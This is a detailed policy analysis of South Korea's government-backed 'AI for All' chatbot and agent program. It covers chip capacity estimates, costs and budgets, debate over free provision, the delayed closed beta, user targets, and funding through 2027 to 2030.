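| Longer answers, including hidden reasoning | 10,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 18,000 | 9.2 million |
| Larger, slower model | 2,500 | 4 | 500 | 18,000 | 9.2 million |
| Larger model and longer answers | 2,500 | 4 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 2.3 million |
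| The same, with an agent making more requests | 2,500 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 0.9 million |

Nam acknowledged that the first row is favorable. It assumes a light, well-optimized model and short, simple questions, while some Korean companies are building models with more than 500 billion parameters, about seven times the size of Llama 3.3.

Gong's figure for 2027, 10 million daily users on 2,000 chips, comes to 5,000 users per chip. That is about a fourteenth of Nam's number and close to the figure in the row for a larger model and longer answers. Officials may have reached it in some other way, but they don't seem to be planning around the most favorable benchmark.

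The 512 chips lent in 2026 can serve about 2.6 million people a day, at 5,000 people per chip. This would be enough for 10 million monthly users if no more than about a quarter of them came on the same day. A quarter is plausible at the start, because many people open a new app a few times and then stop, but the share would quickly grow past that if people used the service every day.

The three services can't pool their chips, however, so the smaller allocations are much tighter. Kakao, for example, aims for 5 million monthly users. With 256 chips, it could handle about 1.3 million people a day, again around a quarter of its monthly users. With 128, it could handle 640,000, or about one in eight, and would need to add its own chips or rely on smaller models to meet its target. Its partner FuriosaAI could help.

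### Whether unlimited use is affordable

An official at an AI service company told Nam that the tight timetable looked feasible because companies had already been working on chatbots, but the official couldn't see how anyone would cover the token costs.

Nam gave several reasons to expect those costs to grow. The program aims at people who are new to AI, and their conversations may become long. Long conversations cost more than their length suggests, because the model has to take account of the earlier conversation each time it answers. People who now pay for AI may also bring their heaviest work to a service offered without limits. Agents use many more tokens than a chatbot, since one request to book a hospital visit can involve a dozen steps the user never sees.

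Lee Jong-geun answered at the briefing that the 2026 chips are for building the services, and that the number for serving the public in 2027 could differ. Lee added that officials had discussed the supply with companies beforehand.

That answer works well for the autumn, when the companies were developing their services and testing them with fewer users, but less well for the last 17 days of December. The services open to the whole population on 15 December, the 2027 money isn't available until 1 January, and newly leased chips may take even longer to start running. The winners will have to handle the period of greatest publicity with the 512 chips and whatever they add themselves.

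Gong claims that 250 billion won is enough for 2027, but that depends on how popular the services become. If all of the roughly 23 million Koreans who use generative AI used AI for All every day, the services would need 4,600 chips at 5,000 users per chip, and rent alone would cost about 370 billion won at the price estimated above. If the whole population used it daily, the rent would be about 830 billion won. Neither is likely in the first full year. A budget that covered 10 million daily users would be enough for AI for All to become one of the most heavily used AI services in the country, so Gong's claim is reasonable as long as "unlimited" doesn't attract automated use on a scale that no budget could cover.

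The more serious problem is that companies have an incentive to give worse answers. Every answer costs the company money, and free users bring in none directly, so the cheapest way to keep a promise of unlimited use is to answer most questions briefly with a small model. Nam described this as a dilemma between quality and staying free, since small models may struggle with difficult questions and public services. MSIT's idea of linking the 2027 chips to usage would give companies a reason to keep quality up, because people stop using a bad chatbot.

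### After the state support ends

Officials said at the July briefing that the state would support infrastructure for five years, 김세현 reported. The National Assembly still has to approve the money each year. One unsolved problem 최 and 윤 listed is the need for a business model that keeps the service free after public support ends.

Serving 10 million daily users for 250 billion won a year costs 25,000 won per user, or about 2,100 won a month. If 8% of those users bought a paid tier, roughly the share of Korean AI users who pay for a service now, each subscriber would have to contribute about 26,000 won a month to cover that cost, plus the cost of their own extra use. That would be hard to charge when the free version is supposed to be almost as good as a paid one.

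Advertising and commissions need to raise only 2,100 won per user per month, which looks easier for companies that already have advertising, banking and shopping businesses. Costs per answer should also fall as chips and models improve. But the fee rule keeps advertising out of the functions people use most, so the companies would have to earn the money from the specialized services, most of which don't exist yet.

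The presidential office has answered the worry about subsidies by saying that state support is temporary. On the day of the July briefing, Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of policy, wrote on Facebook that the government would carry the risk of the early stage and step back once the market could sustain itself. 전자신문 reported the post and called the state a "market organizer". This answer is incomplete because it leaves open what happens to the free service if the market still can't sustain itself when the state wants to leave. A company in that position would want to weaken the free version or charge for it, and the fee rule binds the company only while its agreement lasts.

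Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told 김 that the state could crowd out private companies if it developed public chatbots itself, and that it should instead be the first customer for Korean products. AI for All avoids part of this problem because private companies build the services, but a startup selling a chatbot subscription must still compete with three free services that run on publicly funded chips. Ko also wanted the government to publish its chip distribution criteria early and to reserve some chips for small companies and university laboratories.

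### What the president said about free provision

Two weeks before the launch, President Lee Jae-myung said at a cabinet meeting that providing the service free was "not very desirable", after Bae had presented this as the program's main strength. 김동원's report for ZDNet Korea on 1 December quoted that remark, but the headline put a stronger phrase, "opposition to free provision of AI for All", in quotation marks after the president's title.

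*李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026) explains more fully that President Lee wanted a way to charge for the service "without imposing a burden". Lee argued that people undervalue free things, so users should pay something to show that the service has value, even if they get the money back. Lee also said that the program must not fail.

The headline is therefore partly right. The president did argue against a price of zero, but not for making people bear the cost. Lee put forward several ideas, and they would work quite differently:

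| Idea | How it would work | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payment with a refund | Users pay a fee and get at least as much back, perhaps in local currency, which people can spend only in a particular area | Mostly the state |
| AI coupons | The state gives people coupons, and they choose which company receives the money | The state |
| Data dividend | People who use Korean AI receive a reward for the data they produce | Not settled |
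| Study points | People who use AI for All to learn earn points that they can convert into local currency | Not settled |

Based on Lee's remark about paying and getting money back, 최 expects that officials are likely to discuss the refund in local currency. Bae responded to the data dividend by suggesting that people who share data about their activity could receive mileage points. According to 박, Bae had made a similar proposal on social media on 2 July, before the tender opened, to return tokens and revenue from AI to the public, so the president's proposal was less of a surprise to the ministry than the headline suggests.

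The coupons are the most substantial idea because they address a real weakness of paying companies a fixed amount to run a service, which Lee said gives them no reason to work hard. With coupons, a company earns more when more people choose it. MSIT's plan to link chips to usage creates a similar incentive, but coupons let users decide directly and would reward a service that people value even if they use it only occasionally.

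Coupons would be difficult to combine with unlimited use, though. Split among about 52 million residents, 250 billion won is about 4,800 won per person a year. If each question used up part of that, the coupon would become the kind of limit the tender forbids for essential functions. A coupon for a year's flat subscription would avoid this, but the company would bear the financial risk of heavy use.

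The refund is less convincing. People who already pay for AI wouldn't mind paying first, but they need the program least. Someone like Yoon in Daegu would have to enter payment details for a service she has never tried and trust that she would get her money back. Even a small fee would put off some of the older and poorer people the government says it wants to reach. On 13 July, Bae had promised that everyone could use the service without worrying about the cost, as 정 reported.

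Lee argues for the data dividend on the grounds that more use produces more data, which improves Korean AI, so people who use it more should gain more. But rewarding volume encourages people to hold pointless conversations or write a program to do it for them. The state would then pay for the chips used to answer them and pay again for data worth very little. Rewarding useful corrections, or records that a company specifically asked for, would be easier to defend.

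Neither 김동원 nor 최 reports any change to the rules. Lee asked officials to examine the proposals, and no decision appears to have followed by 6 December. The rule that essential functions must be free therefore still applies, and the services should be free when they open on 15 December. If the government adopts fees with refunds, it will need to change that rule and probably its agreements with all three companies.

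## The timetable from the September beta to 2030

AI for All is on course to open in December, as scheduled in the tender, although its beta started more than two weeks late and was open only to insiders.

| Step | Plan in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of winners | August | MSIT announced them on 28 August |
| Agreements | Early September | Kick-off meeting on 4 September |
| Beta | Late September | Closed beta from 16 October |
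| Full launch | December | Set for 15 December |
| Upgrade to "one agent per person" | 2027 | Science minister Bae expects the finished form around the end of 2027 |
| End of the program | 2030 | No change announced |

Most of the July dates come from 안's account of the briefing for bidders. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* gave late September for the beta, and The Next Web gave 2030 as the end date. 김세현 reported that Gong Jin-ho of MSIT announced the 2027 upgrade at the briefing.

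The kick-off meeting took place when the companies were due to sign their agreements, so the signing probably ran on time, although all three may not have signed by then. The winners have 109 days between their selection and the launch.

### What counted as a beta

The tender allowed both open betas, which anyone can join, and closed betas, which admit only people the company chooses. Lee Jong-geun of MSIT said at the briefing that companies that were ready could open their betas to the whole population in September, while others could widen access in stages. Each company was to plan the approach that would best prepare it for December and discuss it with the government.

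Lee did not specify a minimum number of testers, a list of functions or a minimum length, so a trial with a few hundred employees would qualify just as well as one with a million volunteers. Some coverage promised more. *South Korea Offers Every Citizen Free Unlimited AI Access*, a blog post by the data-training company Enterprise DNA, told readers to expect "a public beta" in late September.

### How the beta ran

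At the kick-off meeting, KT expected to start in late September or early October, SK Telecom in October after the Chuseok holiday, and Kakao in mid-October, according to the questions and answers that 안 published. All three planned to begin with basic chatbot functions.

At the end of September, 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*, confirmed that the trial would start in October with a limited group. On 14 October, 김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*, reported that MSIT had scheduled its first inspection for 16 October, when officials would privately review the beta services and the plans for running them. The closed beta began on the same day. Newsway's 유선희 wrote that the first testers would be people from the consortium companies and public institutions, and that the companies would check stability and user experience.

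The delay had no single official explanation. SK Telecom cited the holiday, and KT was still discussing how far to connect search and other services. Kim Kyung-man, MSIT's head of AI policy, said the government was being careful about safety and personal data because the service was new. The holiday and the extra week given to bidders in August could together account for most of the delay.

MSIT appears not to have published the number of testers or its inspection findings. The group of testers was probably small compared with the intended audience. The three consortiums have 52 members, including the lead companies. If each member had supplied 100 testers, 5,200 people would have tried the services, or about one for every 2,900 of the 15 million monthly users the companies together hope to have by the end of the year.

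Access to the beta seems to have stayed narrow. KT had planned to add testers and tasks in November, but on 1 December 송 still described the beta as a service for people involved in the project. The public will therefore probably go from no access to full access in one day, before the companies have seen how their systems behave with millions of real users. The companies can reasonably test whether the computers stay up by simulating heavy traffic with software, but they will learn little that way about what a 75-year-old who has never used AI will ask, or whether that person will understand the answer.

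KT gave the most detail about its trial, at a press briefing covered on 7 October by 안 (2026), in *여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지"⋯KT '모두의 AI', '실행형 AI' 겨냥 [종합]*. Testers would first ask about the weather, daily life, shares, government policies, cars and property. If they asked about a benefit, the chatbot would explain who qualifies and then link to a site such as Government24.

Lee Kyung-nam, who runs search at KT's partner Daum, said an agent could misunderstand a request and book something the user didn't want, and that the beta would be used to examine this. But the beta starts with questions and answers, so it can't reveal booking errors until booking is added. If KT added such tasks in November as planned, it had about six weeks at most to test them, so the functions most likely to cost users money would have had the shortest trial.

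### Whether the late beta broke a rule

Missing the September date for the beta probably didn't breach a binding term. 안 reported in July that the winners had to start a beta in September, but Lee Jong-geun said on the same day that MSIT would settle the details with the winners to suit a December launch.

Kim likewise said in September that the companies' business plans scheduled the public release for December, and that the ministry would announce more exact beta dates with that in mind. The agreements make the proposals binding, so the companies appear to be committed to the December release.

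An auditor could confirm this by checking whether the call guide or any of the agreements lists the beta as a separate obligation with its own date. Even if one does, MSIT would find it hard to justify a penalty, because its head of AI policy sat beside the companies while they announced October dates, and the ministry then planned its inspection around the new schedule.

The December deadline is stricter because the July rules required a public-service agent by then as well as a chatbot. If the ministry ever accuses a winner of missing a deadline, the reason is more likely to be the limited agent than the late beta.

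### The case for a short schedule

At the July briefing, a questioner suggested that a September beta and a December launch left too little time. Lee Jong-geun agreed that the schedule was tight but said the winners would build a service on existing models, which can take much less time than developing a model.

KT could use two models from its partner Upstage, Solar Pro 4 for complex documents and reasoning and Solar Mini 4 for the simpler work of sorting requests. Cha Kyung-hoon, who leads KT's agent platform team, said KT's system followed OpenAI's technical format, so adding or replacing a model wouldn't be very difficult. Kakao showed its screens and main functions to developers on 14 October, less than seven weeks after winning its bid. By 2 December, all three companies were making final checks of their main functions, according to Kim.

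The argument works much less well for agents, where the model is only one of several things that have to be ready. These were some of the unfinished parts in October:

- SK Telecom was still developing its function for phoning restaurants on a user's behalf. The company was also reviewing problems with identity checks, security and payments.
- KT and its partners hadn't agreed on who would authorize the final step of a booking.
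- KT planned to start by explaining how to fill in a form, and to avoid entering most identifying details for the user.
- KT's users would log in with a Daum account at first. A single login for all its partners' services was due in the first half of 2027.

These depend on contracts, security work and permission from other organizations, so a better model wouldn't have finished any of them much sooner. Lee's defense therefore covered only building a chatbot, while the tender also called for an agent.

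People inside the project also felt the pressure. Lee Geon-su, Daum's chief executive, told partners on 12 October that they had done well to reach the beta so quickly, 안 reported. Yoon Hyun-sang, who plans SK Telecom's A.dot services, said the company preferred to release quickly and improve the product in response to customers because the big foreign companies were moving so fast.

That approach is sensible for a chatbot, since a clumsy answer about the weather does little harm and users can complain about it. It suits an agent less well, because a mistaken booking can take up a restaurant table and the customer may not find out until later.

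KT promised some functions for December that go beyond a basic chatbot. Its service should remember earlier conversations and use them to send reminders. In a demonstration video from KT, the AI reminded a delivery driver that a vehicle inspection was due and helped book it. KT also planned to offer image and 3D model generation with technology from NC AI.

### The launch date

The newest reports put the launch on 15 December. 최 wrote on 1 December that the service would appear "around" that date, and MSIT announced the next day that all three services would open together on the 15th. Telecompaper's *Korea to launch govt-backed AI for All services on 15 December* also reported that the consortiums were completing their final reviews.

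As of 6 December, nothing suggests a further delay. MSIT promised a launch by the end of the year, so if a serious fault appeared in the final checks, it could postpone the 15 December launch by up to 16 days and still keep that promise. Postponing would be better than opening a faulty service to the whole country, though the publicity around the 15th makes it harder.

### What the target of 10 million users means

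The project aims for at least 10 million monthly active users, 박 reported in August. The article doesn't specify whether that figure is for each company or for all three combined. The combined total is much more likely, because each company gave a target of about 5 million for the end of 2026 at the kick-off meeting, and they are unlikely to have announced plans for half of what the ministry required.

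Several similar figures are easy to confuse with this one:

| Figure | What it measures | When |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million a month | The project's target, most likely for all three services | No date given |
| 5 million a month | Each company's own target | End of 2026 |
| 10 million a month | SK Telecom's target for its own service | 2027 |
| 20 million people | The load KT is preparing its system to handle | No date given |
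| 10 million a day | MSIT's estimate of what its proposed budget can support | 2027 |

The companies' targets add up to 15 million, but this doesn't mean 15 million different people. Someone who tries all three services in a month counts three times. The number of different people is:

people = total of the three counts − people who use exactly two services − 2 × people who use all three

If nobody used all three services, up to 5 million people could use two and the total would still represent 10 million people. If more than that used two, the companies could meet their own targets while the program effectively missed its target.

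MSIT may find this overlap hard to measure. Kim expected people to sign up for each service separately, so each company will know only its own users. A survey could estimate the overlap without requiring the companies to share personal data.

The end-of-year targets are also very ambitious. The services will be open for 17 days in December, so each would need an average of about 290,000 new users a day to reach 5 million. Kakao can promote its service inside KakaoTalk. KT said it wouldn't recruit people too aggressively, which is hard to reconcile with a target of 5 million. A count on 31 December will mostly measure how well the companies advertised the launch. The count for February or March will be more informative, because by then people who were only curious will have stopped using the services.

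### What happens to a weak service

Kim said that by about March 2027 the ministry would be able to see which services people used most and how active those users were. Each service's share of the chip budget would then probably depend on use. That is a substantial incentive, since about 170 billion of the 250 billion won proposed for 2027 was for chips. Each consortium was also to receive 10 billion won directly, so an unpopular service would keep some support.

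If the three services had 6 million, 3 million and 1 million monthly users in March, and MSIT divided 2,000 chips in proportion, they would get 1,200, 600 and 200 chips. Each chip would serve 5,000 monthly users, so the smallest service wouldn't be slower than the others. But if that service then doubled its audience, each of its chips would have to serve twice as many people until the next allocation. A service that improved after a poor start could therefore slow down as it gained users, unless MSIT adjusted the shares often or kept some chips in reserve.

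The choice of measure could also reverse the result. If 5 million people open one service once a month and 2 million people use another ten times, the first has more than twice as many monthly users, but the second handles four times as many requests and so needs more chips. Kim mentioned both the number of subscribers and their activity but did not say how much each would count.

Lee Jong-geun's preference for perceived quality over benchmark scores is a good principle for a public service, but user numbers measure that quality imperfectly. People may stay with a mediocre service because it is already on their phones, and a good service for farmers or people with disabilities may never attract millions of users. Regular user surveys or blind comparisons of the services' answers would measure perceived quality more directly.

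Replacing a company is the most severe sanction anyone has suggested. Lee Jong-geun said in July that winning once shouldn't entitle a poor service to permanent support. Lee said the government needed to consider choosing a new company after an annual review if a service had markedly few users. Lee was answering a question and set no threshold, date or procedure.

MSIT sounded less interested in dropping anyone by September. Kim wanted the three consortiums to compete on quality but also cooperate and grow together. Kim also said the winners' contest scores were almost the same, so they give little indication of which service might prove the weakest.

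Replacing a service would also be slow. The first contest will have taken 155 days from the opening of the tender to the launch. If MSIT reviewed the services at the end of 2027 and started a new contest of the same length in January, the new service would open in early June 2028. Users of the old service would also need a way to transfer their saved conversations and settings. Cutting a weak service's chips is a more credible threat because it is much easier to do.

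An annual review could still be useful without a replacement. If MSIT used it to publish each service's returning users, share of domestic models and complaint record, people could compare the three services, and the companies would have a reason to fix problems before the figures came out.

### Whether the program ends in 2028 or 2030

The best-supported end date is 2030, which The Next Web took from the bidding documents. Counting 2026 as the first year, this date also matches the five years of infrastructure support that officials promised in July. Because the services open late in 2026, a five-year program would provide only a little over four years of public service.

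The claim about 2028 comes from Enterprise DNA, which wrote that funding was "locked in through 2028". The post credits AFP, via the website TechXplore, so the year may come from a more reliable source than the blog. But the post also contains serious mistakes. It says 23 million Koreans pay for ChatGPT, when roughly 2 million pay for any AI service, and it gives the original bid deadline as the date by which the government would choose the winners. No official mentioned 2028 in the answers that 안 published from the July briefing and the September kick-off.

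The two dates could both be correct if they described different things, so it helps to separate the program, the agreements and the money:

| Commitment | How long it lasts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Through 2030 | A plan in the bidding documents |
| Each winner's agreement | Not public | Binding on the company while it lasts |
| The state's budget | Through 2027 | The National Assembly has passed the 2027 budget |

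The length of the agreements matters most to the winners. Lee's mention of an annual review suggests that the agreements may last several years, but MSIT could equally sign a new one every year. A company with an agreement through 2030 could reasonably invest in its own chips and sign long contracts with partners, but doing so would be a large risk for a company that had to renew every December.

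Funding is the least certain part of the timetable after next year. The National Assembly approves spending one year at a time, so the 2027 budget can't pay for the services in 2028. The government may intend to fund them through 2028, but neither that funding nor funding for the years up to 2030 is guaranteed. Support could also end before the program's planned term does, because the presidential office plans to step back once the market can sustain itself.

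The government should present its 2028 budget proposal around September 2027, about nine months after the services open. The proposal will be the first firm evidence of whether the state intends to keep funding the services, and by then the ministry will know how many people still use them.
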